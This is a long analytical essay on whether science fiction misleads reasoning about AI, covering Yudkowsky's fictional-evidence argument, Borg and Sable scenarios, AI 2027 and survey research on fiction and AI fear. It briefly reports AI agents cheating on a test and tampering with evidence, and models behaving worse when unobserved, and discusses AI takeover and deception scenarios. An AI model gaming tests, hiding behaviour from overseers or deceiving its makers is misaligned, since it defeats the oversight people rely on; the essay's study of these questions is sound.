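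Yudkowsky thinks viewers who know about this bias can't fully correct for it by, say, discounting the heroic victories, because a story can't express uncertainty. In his parody of a story that tries to, Bob Merkelthud creeps into an alien spacecraft carrying the only weapon that works on Space Monsters, which is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%. The other 5% covers possibilities too minor to list. There is also a significant chance that Susan Wifflefoofer is there instead.

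A careful forecast has to leave some things uncertain, but nobody would finish a novel written that way. Characters can be ignorant, but their author has to decide every detail, down to the colour of someone's earrings. People then refer to all these decisions by a short name such as "*The Matrix*", which makes them seem like a single idea that is either right or wrong.

### Ninety-eight missing bits

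Yudkowsky next objects that a story picks one possibility out of a vast number without giving any reason for the choice. He measures the information needed to make such a choice in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the number of possibilities. Twenty bits can single out one item from about a million, which is why the game Twenty Questions works.

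He treats the idea that AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit claim. In his view, someone who opens a discussion with it is missing 98 bits of evidence. Each bit is a factor of two, so this person has singled out a possibility at odds of about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹. This is like trying to reach a particular stranger by dialling ten random digits, when the hard part is finding out the number.

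The same calculation shows that nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the possibility worth discussing. The claim starts at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, and 98 bits of evidence raise them to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Only seven more bits raise the odds to 32 to 1 in favour, or 97%.

The figure of 98 is only an illustration, which Yudkowsky doesn't derive, and it would be hard to say how many bits a film's plot contains. A vaguer claim needs far fewer bits. Authors also don't choose at random. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, *The World Set Free*, and had the general idea right, though his bombs burned for days. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that an author's choice deserves an "appropriate weight of evidence", as the opinion of one person who may or may not have been trying to forecast.

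He and Soares later used Wells to warn against the opposite mistake. A person who rejects a warning about AI because it sounds like a film is also letting fiction decide what to believe. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, on the website of their 2025 book, they imagine that President Roosevelt had first come across the idea of a nuclear bomb in Wells's novel, and so might have dismissed the letter that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard sent him in 1939.

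### From three zebras to three Borg

In the *Terminator* films, nuclear war begins on 29 August 1997. Viewers did not spend that day in fallout shelters, so they evidently didn't take the films as prophecy. Yudkowsky suspects that they treat the events as having happened on another planet similar to Earth. When someone says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", they answer that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the same tone they might use to mention the fall of an Italian city-state in the fourteenth century.

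People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. A film supplies a vivid example.

Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Somebody had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, as a sign that linking brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

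His passage on the Borg describes a related habit and begins with the example of zebras. A person who sees three zebras forms the category "zebra". When they next see a striped, horse-shaped animal, they assume without thinking that it will be fast and good to eat, like the others.

Yudkowsky thinks the same thing happens when people watch three Borg on a screen. They form the category "Borg" and put into it any human with a brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals between a brain and a machine. They then expect such people to be cold and uncompassionate, to dress in black leather and to walk with heavy mechanical steps, like the Borg they have seen.

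He adds that journalists do not believe the future will contain Borg, but when somebody mentions brain-computer interfaces they wonder whether it will. They don't ask how anyone knows that "computer-assisted telepathy makes people less nice", or consider that nobody has ever met a Borg and that they are forming "a racial stereotype based on literally zero evidence".

The inference works for zebras because the three animals are a sample of real zebras, whereas the three Borg show only what a television crew thought would frighten people in 1989. Patients who have brain implants are a better source of evidence about how an implant affects someone's character.

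The passage concerns people with implants, who are at least the same kind of thing as a Borg drone. Generalizing from the Borg to an AI that was never human is a bigger leap. The passage is also a guess about how viewers think, and Yudkowsky supports it with anecdotes, not experiments on people who watch *Star Trek*. Elsewhere in the essay he relies on research in which a glimpse of a single word shifted people's estimates, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known results of that kind. His logical point doesn't depend on those results. Even if no viewer had ever made the mistake, three actors in costume would not be evidence about implants.

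He also worries that such questions crowd out others. Journalists ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which he compares to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. "Remembered fictions rush in and do your thinking for you," he writes. Someone who starts with *The Matrix* imagines a long war against robot armies and asks which side will win, but is unlikely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on the way people build the first ones.

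### Multiplying out a Borg story

Numbers help show how adding detail to a story lowers its probability. Suppose someone predicts that AI will turn out like the Borg. The prediction is correct only if four conditions are met. The probabilities here are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | Invented probability | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
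| AI systems act as one agent | 0.3 | 30% |
| They want to absorb humans | 0.1 | 3% |
| Nobody can bargain with them | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| They win | 0.3 | 0.45% |

None of the four conditions is absurd, but the whole story has a chance of less than 1 in 200. Adding a fifth condition could only make the story less likely, though it would probably make it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with a description of an invented woman named Linda, who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

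A low probability for the Borg story is weak evidence about the broader claim that humans will lose control of AI in some way. An actuary can be almost certain that a man of ninety will die within twenty years without knowing what will kill him. Humans could instead lose control to several AIs that compete with one another, have no use for human bodies and make plenty of deals. If forty other stories were each as likely as the Borg story, and no two could happen together, the probability that one of the 41 would happen would be 41 × 0.45%, or about 18%.

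The forty stories are also invented, and in many other stories people keep control. The actuary is confident because there are records of how long other people lived. Nobody has such records for superintelligence, so the broad claim needs a general reason why most paths would lead to the same outcome. The reason usually given is instrumental convergence, but Gallow's work suggests that it is weaker than its supporters thought.

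### Thought experiments are fictions too

Invented events can teach people something, and philosophers and physicists have long used them to test ideas. Galileo asked his readers to suppose, with Aristotle, that heavier things fall faster, and then to imagine a light stone tied to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. It can't do both, so the reader learns without an experiment that something is wrong with the assumption.

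Galileo's stones are as fictional as the Borg, but his argument is legitimate because readers can check every step and because it would work just as well with cannonballs. He also draws a conclusion only about what Aristotle's assumption implies, not about how often stones fall in pairs.

A rough test for any story offered as an argument is to change the details the author chose for effect and see whether the conclusion still holds. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser passes, since a machine that made postage stamps would illustrate the same point. The example helps to show that a very capable machine with a pointless goal is conceivable, if the reader accepts what Bostrom means by intelligence, but it can't show that anyone is likely to build one.

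The Borg don't show that linked minds become cruel. Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* also has linked minds, in packs of dog-like creatures, and the packs vary widely in character. The difference reflects the writers' tastes. But the Borg can still expose an assumption that viewers may hold, that every army has a commander who could be captured or bribed. The enemy in "Q Who" has no commander, so a viewer can ask whether a swarm of AI agents would have one, though answering that requires studying the agents.

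Writing a story can also raise such questions for its author. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives an example in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. When his team played war games about the future of AI, some players had their advanced AIs design a working lie detector. Rival governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking a treaty, so they could agree to treaties that neither side would otherwise have trusted. The president also used the detector to test officials' loyalty, which set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before. The game gave them a possibility worth examining, but they would still have to work out whether such a device is feasible.

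### Sable and the charge of theology

Critics have turned the complaint about fictional evidence against Yudkowsky himself. One of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story in which an invented company, Galvanic, builds an AI called Sable that destroys humanity. Sable has a long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a later retelling.

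*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) contains the most forceful attack. The three writers founded the AI company Mechanize and begin by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the debate. They expected a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence, but they found parables. The chapter explaining why AIs would end up with alien motives contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two creatures watching the Earth from above, and more than 1,400 words about the training of an imaginary AI called Mink. By their account, the chapter cites effectively no research on real models.

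Barnett and colleagues also argue that no observation could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares take a chatbot's bad behavior as support, but they discount good behavior because companies train chatbots to seem friendly, which makes friendliness weak evidence of what is inside. Barnett and colleagues say that by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They compare the method to theology because it consists of long chains of reasoning about immensely powerful beings that don't exist and ends with a choice between salvation and doom.

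One of the book's parables does fail the test of changing the details. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that AI might improve slowly enough for people to correct its faults along the way. They answer in their online appendix that it would hardly matter how fast a brood of enslaved dragons grew up, since the adults would look at each other, nod and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons mature. A more basic problem is that the parable assumes all the dragons would stay hostile, wait and then act together, when the dispute is about whether AIs would do that.

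But the critics tell stories too. One is about poisoned cookies. In another, people use genetic engineering to make their descendants cleverer over many generations, and they have plenty of chances to notice problems before the enhanced humans could defeat everyone else. These are reasonable thought experiments, and readers can judge them by the same test as the dragons.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the Sable scenario "isn't a prediction", and that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they say that ten stories, or a hundred, might have been more convincing than one, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They set the story in the near future because that was easier to write, and chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. They call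 it "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because the real future would probably be so odd that a faithful account would confuse people, as an account of social media would have confused most people in 1925.

This is a good answer to anyone who criticizes the plot, and it agrees with the arithmetic of the forty stories. But they give another reason for including Sable, which is that some people find the danger "a lot more real" when they imagine one path vividly. That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, in which he wondered how badly a two-hour film could damage a person's judgement. A story can help a reader who accepts the argument but feels nothing about it. It will also have much the same effect on a reader who should have found the argument weak.

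Another defender, a LessWrong contributor who signs as S.K., answers the charge about evidence paragraph by paragraph in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. regards Yudkowsky's love of metaphor as an unfortunate quirk and thinks a few phrases could sum up each chapter's argument. Barnett and colleagues had said that the bad behaviour of real chatbots looks human rather than alien. S.K. answers that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, developed an obsession with spirals that nobody can easily explain, and adds that human motives would be little comfort, since ordinary people have joined in genocide. S.K. also argues that current models have not plotted against humanity because none could survive without people, so they would gain nothing by trying.

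One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' critique defends arguing from logic alone, because the most worrying behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. When researchers do produce it in a laboratory, they say, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another commenter, who is fairly convinced of the danger, thinks the book's argument for it is not particularly strong and wishes the critics had attacked a better one. In that argument, an AI is dangerous if its preferences differ from what people collectively want, even if they are not alien.

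The defenders are right that an argument about future machines can be sound before anyone has built them. It still has to be tested against evidence at some point, and this one can be. If models hide bad behaviour when they expect to be caught, they should behave worse when they believe that nobody is testing them. The tentative LessWrong experiment provides a little evidence of this, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less once the prompt mentioned a benchmark. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't support either side as clearly. The agents tampered with evidence, much as Yudkowsky would expect, but they started by cheating on a test, a kind of cheating that Barnett and colleagues had already listed among the most plausible risks.

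### AI 2027

The best-known scenario of this kind, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025, a few months before the book. Written by Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, it describes the near future month by month. An imaginary company, OpenBrain, automates its programming early in 2027. China steals its model, and OpenBrain's AI speeds up its own development until it becomes superintelligent at the end of the year. A committee must decide whether to slow down. Humans survive in the ending where it does, but in the other the race continues and the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030.

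Unlike the Borg's writers, Kokotajlo's team was trying to predict the future. They put dates and numbers on events, published their calculations alongside the story and collected comments from more than a hundred people on a draft. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the story several times to make it more gripping. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that "the probability of literally this scenario happening is extremely small."

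Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's promises, calls *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" dressed up with interactive graphs. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he identifies its literary techniques with help from a novelist. For example, just when a reader might ask how the fictional company OpenBrain built its third system, the scene moves to the President's advisers, who have seen the system in a briefing. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 is harsher and classes *AI 2027* as "disguised fan fiction" presented as science or policy advice.

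Marcus also calculates a probability for the darker ending. He supposes that it needs eight things to happen, gives each a 5% chance and treats them as independent. The result is about 4 in 100 billion, and he concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid. He admits that independence is a simplification, but it is the main reason the result is so small. An AI that could automate research would make several later steps much easier. If the first step kept its 5% chance and each of the other seven had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the result would be 0.04%, which is ten million times larger. Either figure would apply only to that particular story, which its authors already consider very unlikely.

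In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Eli Lifland, who wrote much of the scenario, describes a difficulty that multiplying the probabilities of its steps doesn't capture. Suppose that every month there is a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. In any single month, there will probably be none, but the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. A writer who always picks the likeliest next step will therefore leave out extraordinary events, and a future without any is unlikely. A writer who includes one has to choose which, and will almost certainly choose wrong. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more of them. The team did choose a specific goal for the AI, although he recalls giving that goal only a 10% or 20% chance.

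Writing the forecast as a story drew far more readers than a spreadsheet would have, but it also made the date in the title harder to change. By publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast (the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late) had moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 partly because he still thought it the most likely single year, and partly because, as Alexander admits in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed, but many readers took the title as the team's central forecast.

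Kokotajlo's remedy for false certainty is more stories, so that readers see many possible futures instead of one. The two endings were a start, and Lifland says the team also tried to write a happy ending in which humanity had plenty of time to solve the technical problems, but could not make the politics believable. A contest for other people's scenarios drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. The group has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe as a proposal for what governments should do rather than a prediction.

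Unlike Sable's story, *AI 2027* makes predictions that can be proved wrong. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had studied the team's models and expected slower progress, initially thought the scenario farfetched, but a year later they found many of its details "scarily close" to reality. Marcus had expected AI agents to remain little more than demonstrations for years, which now looks wrong.

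These results are good evidence that the team understood how quickly AI was improving. They are much weaker evidence for the part that frightened people, in which the AI deceives its makers and takes over. Nobody can check those chapters yet, and a forecaster could be right about every advance in programming but wrong about the finished system's goals.

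## What studies find about science fiction and fear of AI

Yudkowsky relied mostly on anecdotes when he described how films mislead people about AI. Researchers have since surveyed thousands of people about what they watch and what they fear, and have run a few experiments. Some studies found that people who watch more science fiction are more afraid of AI, others found no link, and a few found that these viewers are more enthusiastic about new technology. Most of this work predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so participants were judging something few of them had used.

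### Two theories of what stories do to viewers

In 1976, George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out cultivation theory, the idea that long exposure to recurring media images shifts what people believe about the world. Someone who watches police dramas every night may come to think the streets are more dangerous than they are, though no single episode persuaded them. Gerbner and Gross measured total television viewing, but later researchers looked at separate genres because science fiction and cookery programmes show viewers very different things.

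The theory predicts that the more hours people spend watching the Borg, the more plausible they will find hostile machine minds. But the effect depends on repetition, and the Borg appear in only about half a dozen of the 178 episodes of *The Next Generation*. Data, an android who is loyal, curious and kind, appears in nearly all of them. A strict reading of the theory therefore predicts that devoted viewers of the series will come to see androids as good colleagues.

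Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, which psychologists think makes its content more persuasive. An absorbed viewer has little attention left for objections and may come to believe more of what the story takes for granted. On this theory, a person absorbed in "The Best of Both Worlds" should change their beliefs more than someone who had the whole series on while cooking. It is harder to predict which belief they would take away, since the story shows both an enemy that refuses to negotiate and a crew that beats it.

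Stories set in deep space may also influence people less than stories set in familiar places. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues describe a result in which people used details from a story they had read to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the setting was fantastic than when it was ordinary.

Both theories can be true, because absorption may be what gives each hour of viewing its effect. Researchers who test them often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear link. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so with a correlation of 0.1, viewing accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in fear. If half of 1,000 people were heavy viewers and half were afraid of AI, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that 275 of the 500 heavy viewers were afraid, compared with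 225 of the 500 light viewers. That difference might matter in a close vote, but it would barely help in guessing whether a particular viewer is afraid.

### Which fear the Borg belong to

In 2019, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted the hopes and fears about AI they found in fiction and elsewhere into four pairs. Pintér (2026) summarises their scheme in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction, AI and robots. Cave and Dihal did not design the scheme for the Borg, who fit some of the pairs much better than others.

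| Hope | Matching fear | How the Borg fit |
|---|---|---|
| Living forever | Losing one's identity | Closely: a drone may live for centuries but has no will of its own |
| Life without compulsory work | Becoming superfluous | Badly: the Collective finds work for everyone |
| Having one's desires fulfilled | Growing apart from other people | In reverse: drones can never get away from one another |
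| Power over others | Rebellion by the machines | Partly: the Borg conquer, but they were never anyone's servants |

The Borg mainly represent the fear of losing one's identity, while Skynet clearly represents the fear of a machine rebellion. A study that finds viewers of *The Terminator* afraid of an uprising may therefore reveal little about how the Borg affect audiences.

Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then surveyed a large representative sample of people in Britain about the eight hopes and fears. Respondents were most familiar with automation and machines that surpass human abilities. Only two of the eight, the hopes for immortality and for life without compulsory work, excited people more than they worried them. The other two hopes must therefore have caused at least as much worry as excitement. The survey is good evidence that the British public finds these ideas unsettling, but people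 could have come to feel that way without films.

### Surveys of viewers

The main evidence that science fiction viewers are more afraid of robots and AI comes from the United States, where Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed a representative sample of 1,541 people in 2015. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how often they watched science fiction. About 26% reported moderate or high fear of autonomous robots and AI. People who watched science fiction more often were more afraid, even after Liang and Lee controlled for demographic differences. Pintér describes the link as moderate.

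Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found no such overall link in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and surveyed 1,205 of them again about six months later. Both times, they asked how much people supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

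In March, each step up a four-step viewing scale was associated with 0.04 points more support, which was not statistically significant. Viewing did not predict how support changed by the autumn either, with an estimate of 0.02 points per step and a standard error of 0.03. The difference in change between the bottom and top of the scale is probably at most about an eighth of a point towards opposition or a quarter of a point towards support. This null result is fairly precise, but it covers only six months, and someone whose beliefs had settled in 1990 would have shown no change in that time.

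The two surveys don't directly contradict each other, because a person can fear AI and still want the government to fund research on it. Brewer and colleagues controlled for more differences between people, such as how closely they followed technology news and how much they deferred to scientists. The link Liang and Lee found might have been weaker if they had done the same.

Viewing did seem to matter when combined with two other habits. The table shows the support for AI that the researchers' model predicts for the second round of interviews.

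| | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows technology news regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about technology regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed the news supported AI more than other people did, and fans who often discussed technology with friends, family or colleagues supported it much less. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news coverage made the menacing films look exaggerated, and that frightening stories may come up more often in conversation. Either explanation could be right, but including these combinations in the model raises the share of variation in support that it explains only from 48.5% to 49.3%.

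The researchers also asked people what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 11% named science fiction, including 35 people who mentioned *Terminator* or Skynet and five who mentioned *Star Trek*. Frequent viewers were more likely to name a film or series, but no more likely to describe AI as an out-of-control danger. Yudkowsky was right that films come to mind when somebody mentions AI, but the people in this sample who named fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else.

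*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans about where they got their information about AI and what they thought it could do. About half thought it could replace human jobs, and 19% thought it could take over the world. People who got their information from entertainment were no more likely than others to expect a takeover.

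Believing that entertainment shows AI realistically made a bigger difference, mostly in a hopeful direction. Among people with a definite view of AI's future, 83% of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who didn't (an odds ratio of 2.8). People who found the portrayals realistic were also less likely to think that AI could replace jobs or spy on people.

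People who thought films portray AI realistically were slightly more likely than those who didn't to think that AI could take over the world, by 24% to 19% (an odds ratio of 1.3). Nader and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant. But with the counts they give, 108 of 455 people and 33 of 175, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Their test may also have included people who were undecided about realism. The result is weak evidence that believing in films makes people expect a takeover.

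The same survey suggests that *Star Trek* does not teach people to fear machines. About 31% of respondents thought the franchise portrayed AI positively, 7% thought it portrayed AI negatively, and half saw a mixture. For *Terminator*, 16% thought the portrayal was positive and 35% thought it was negative. People asked about AI in *Star Trek* may well think of Data or the ship's computer before the Borg, who are cyborgs rather than pure machines.

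A later survey comes closer to what the Borg represent. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist yet, one of which was uploading human minds to a computer. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of uploading, the opposite of what we would expect if the genre taught people to dread joining their minds to machines. Each step up a four-level viewing scale went with 0.31 points more support on a scale from 0 to 4, or nearly a full point from the bottom level to the top.

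Support for making other planets habitable also rose by 0.16 points with each step up in viewing frequency, and absorption seemed to explain most of that link. It did not explain the link between viewing and support for mind uploading. The survey questioned people only once, so those who already liked the idea of uploading may have watched more science fiction.

### The robots people remember

The total amount of science fiction a person watches is a crude measure, because a fan of *WALL-E* and a fan of *The Terminator* may report the same amount. Some researchers have therefore asked about particular characters.

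In *Great Expectations?* (2019), Horstmann and Krämer interviewed 13 students about robots that interact socially with people. Nine referred to robot films, and seven mentioned a fear of robots rising against humans. The researchers then surveyed 433 people online, all with a European cultural background and most of them women. Respondents said which of 16 films and series they had seen, which robots they remembered, and whether they saw those robots as good or bad.

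People who knew more of the fictional robots that respondents saw as bad were more likely to expect real robots to become a threat. The bad robots included the Machines from *The Matrix* and the Cylons, the rebellious robots of *Battlestar Galactica*. But respondents on the whole leaned toward not expecting a threat, as their average answer to the questions about threats was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5.

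Fiction is also associated with more positive expectations of robots. Horstmann and Krämer combined knowledge of fictional robots, reports about real ones and direct contact into one measure of experience, in which fiction counted most. People with more experience expected robots to be more skilled (standardised effect 0.36), and those who expected more skill were more willing to imagine robots in their daily lives.

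In *Optimus Primed*, Banks (2020) asked 410 Americans to name robot characters from memory and then showed them a video of Ray, a real humanoid robot. The number of characters people named did not predict how they judged Ray. Based on its statistics, this test appears to have covered only 49 people, so it could easily have missed a modest link.

People who remembered the characters as good and sympathetic tended to trust Ray slightly more, and were slightly readier to accept an imaginary invitation to work with it. Judgements of the characters and of Ray shared about 7% of their variation (a correlation of about 0.26). Fond memories of R2-D2 may make people trust a real robot, but trusting people might also simply warm to both.

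### Experiments

An experiment can rule out explanations of that kind because the researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. On average, the groups then differ only in what they have seen.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, or killer robots, in a 2013 survey experiment published in 2018. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. According to Pintér's summary, neither the way they framed the weapons nor a reminder of science fiction had a significant effect by itself. People who watched more science fiction were considerably more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had been thinking about the genre beforehand. Viewers of frightening franchises such as *Terminator* were more likely to object than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

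The experiment's clearest findings therefore concern viewing habits, which Young and Carpenter could not assign. The reminder's stronger effect on keen viewers is better evidence that fiction can influence an answer, at least briefly. People can also oppose such weapons without being misled about them, since many object on moral or legal grounds unrelated to any film.

In 2021, James Bingaman, Brewer and two other researchers tested how pictures affect support for AI. Participants read about AI as either a source of progress or a danger out of control, and some also saw an image. Brewer and colleagues later wrote that support was highest when a hopeful text came with a friendly helper robot, and lowest when an alarming text came with a menacing character such as Skynet or Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. A fictional image can reinforce a text with a similar message, though seeing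 one still picture is very different from watching a series for years.

Appel and colleagues, who worked in Germany and Austria, randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two little-known films in full. In *Robot & Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has nothing to do with robots and is about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

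People who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do, scoring 1.00 points higher than the others on a five-point scale and 0.97 points higher two weeks later. They were hardly more willing to use one, with differences of 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the film could have made people noticeably more willing or somewhat less willing without the experiment detecting it.

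Appel and colleagues emphasize an indirect effect more. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, students with a clearer idea felt that the robot fitted their principles better, and those students were more willing to use it. They estimate this indirect effect at about 0.3 points. But only the choice of film was randomized, so the later links are correlations. The last correlation is especially easy to find, because when people say that care robots fit their principles, they are close to saying that they would use one.

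Both films absorbed their audiences about equally, at 5.2 on a seven-point scale, and the results did not depend on how absorbed a student was. This gives no support to narrative transportation, though with only 56 students, the experiment could detect only a strong effect. The experiment shows that a film can leave people with a clear idea of a new machine for at least two weeks, but because the robot was friendly, it can't show that a frightening film would leave them afraid.

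### Which came first, the film or the fear?

Pintér reviewed English-language research published up to 2025. He concludes that fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI and robots, but that its effect on them is neither simple nor uniform. He also points out that researchers have done few experiments and no long-term studies. Most of the evidence for an effect is therefore correlational, and a correlation can arise in several ways even if fiction hasn't changed anyone's mind.

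Fear of AI may affect which films people choose. Some people who worry about machines may enjoy *The Terminator* because it takes their worry seriously, while others avoid it because they sleep badly afterwards. Viewers will be more fearful than other people if the first group is larger, and calmer if the second is. A third factor, such as age, can also influence both viewing and fear. Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca found that Italians born between 1997 and 2003 were considerably more afraid of AI than older people, and they attributed this partly to series such as *Black Mirror*. But that generation also had more of its working life ahead of it when people began to predict that AI would take jobs.

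People are also bad at reporting what they watch. Few could say how many hours of science fiction they saw last month, and some would not count *Black Mirror* as science fiction. Random errors of this kind make a real link between viewing and fear look weaker. If half the variation in the answers about viewing is random error, a true correlation of 0.14 will show up as about 0.10. Other errors could make the link look stronger, for example if people who fear robots remember robot films better.

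Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini questioned 128 engineering students who had watched science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. As Pintér notes, nobody knows what the students believed beforehand, so the films might have raised that proportion, lowered it or left it unchanged.

An average effect of zero can also result from two opposite effects that cancel out. If *The Terminator* makes its viewers more afraid of AI and *WALL-E* makes its viewers less afraid, a survey that counts both as science fiction may find no effect. Young and Carpenter's comparison of franchises suggests that this could happen, as do Horstmann and Krämer's results for bad robots.

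### What people can imagine and what they expect

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) draws on interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of whom was studying science or engineering. Half the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. The researchers asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they thought would happen.

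The students easily imagined bad futures. One described everything in flames and people fighting robots, then added that this probably came from a film whose title he had forgotten. Another answered, "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better hospitals and robots that washed the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap".

Most students did not expect the disasters they described. They thought science fiction contained some truth but exaggerated it, and they tended to place its worst events 100 or 200 years in the future. Only two of the 60 students considered it highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. A few had become more favourable to AI because the films seemed so one-sided.

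This distinction between imagining and expecting helps to explain the surveys. If people first picture AI as it appears in fiction but then discount that picture, many will mention *Terminator* in an interview while their support for AI stays much the same. Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger found something similar in Britain in 2008, when they studied how people discussed genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often brought up science fiction, but frequently as a joke or a quick way to make a point. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may also dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, which is the mistake that Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated with Roosevelt and the atomic bomb.

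The interviews also show a problem with comparing heavy and light viewers. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, though only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight referred to it anyway. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. If the images reach people through jokes, memes and conversation, light viewers will have absorbed them too, and a survey comparing the two groups will miss any effect they share.

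Vicsek and Pinter think the gap exists because hopeful stories are scarce. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of people who grew up with many hopeful stories. People may find bad futures easier to describe whatever they watch, because a good future is largely ordinary life with fewer troubles and has less of a plot than a disaster.

Science fiction mattered less in the second set of interviews. Many students had used ChatGPT or similar programs by then, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought using AI had shown them that the films exaggerated, while others found the films more believable now that a machine could hold a conversation. The sample is small and comes from one city, but the change fits a 2013 study by Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues, which found that when people met a real robot, their hopes and fears moved towards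 what they saw. The surveys of 2015 and 2020 may therefore overstate how much people rely on fiction today.

### How to test the Borg

None of these studies tests the effect of the Borg or group minds in particular, and Pintér's review doesn't describe one that does. *Star Trek* mostly appears in the research as a hopeful series. Horstmann and Krämer asked about one character from *The Next Generation*, Data, whom respondents saw as good.

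Showing people "Q Who" would not separate the effects of the Borg's shared mind and refusal to talk from those of the episode's eighteen deaths and an enemy that nobody can outrun. A better experiment would use four versions of a short film with the same ship, deaths and ending. The strangers would share one mind in two versions and be separate individuals in the other two. Within each pair, they would refuse to talk in one version and bargain in the other. A fifth group would watch a film with no aliens or machines.

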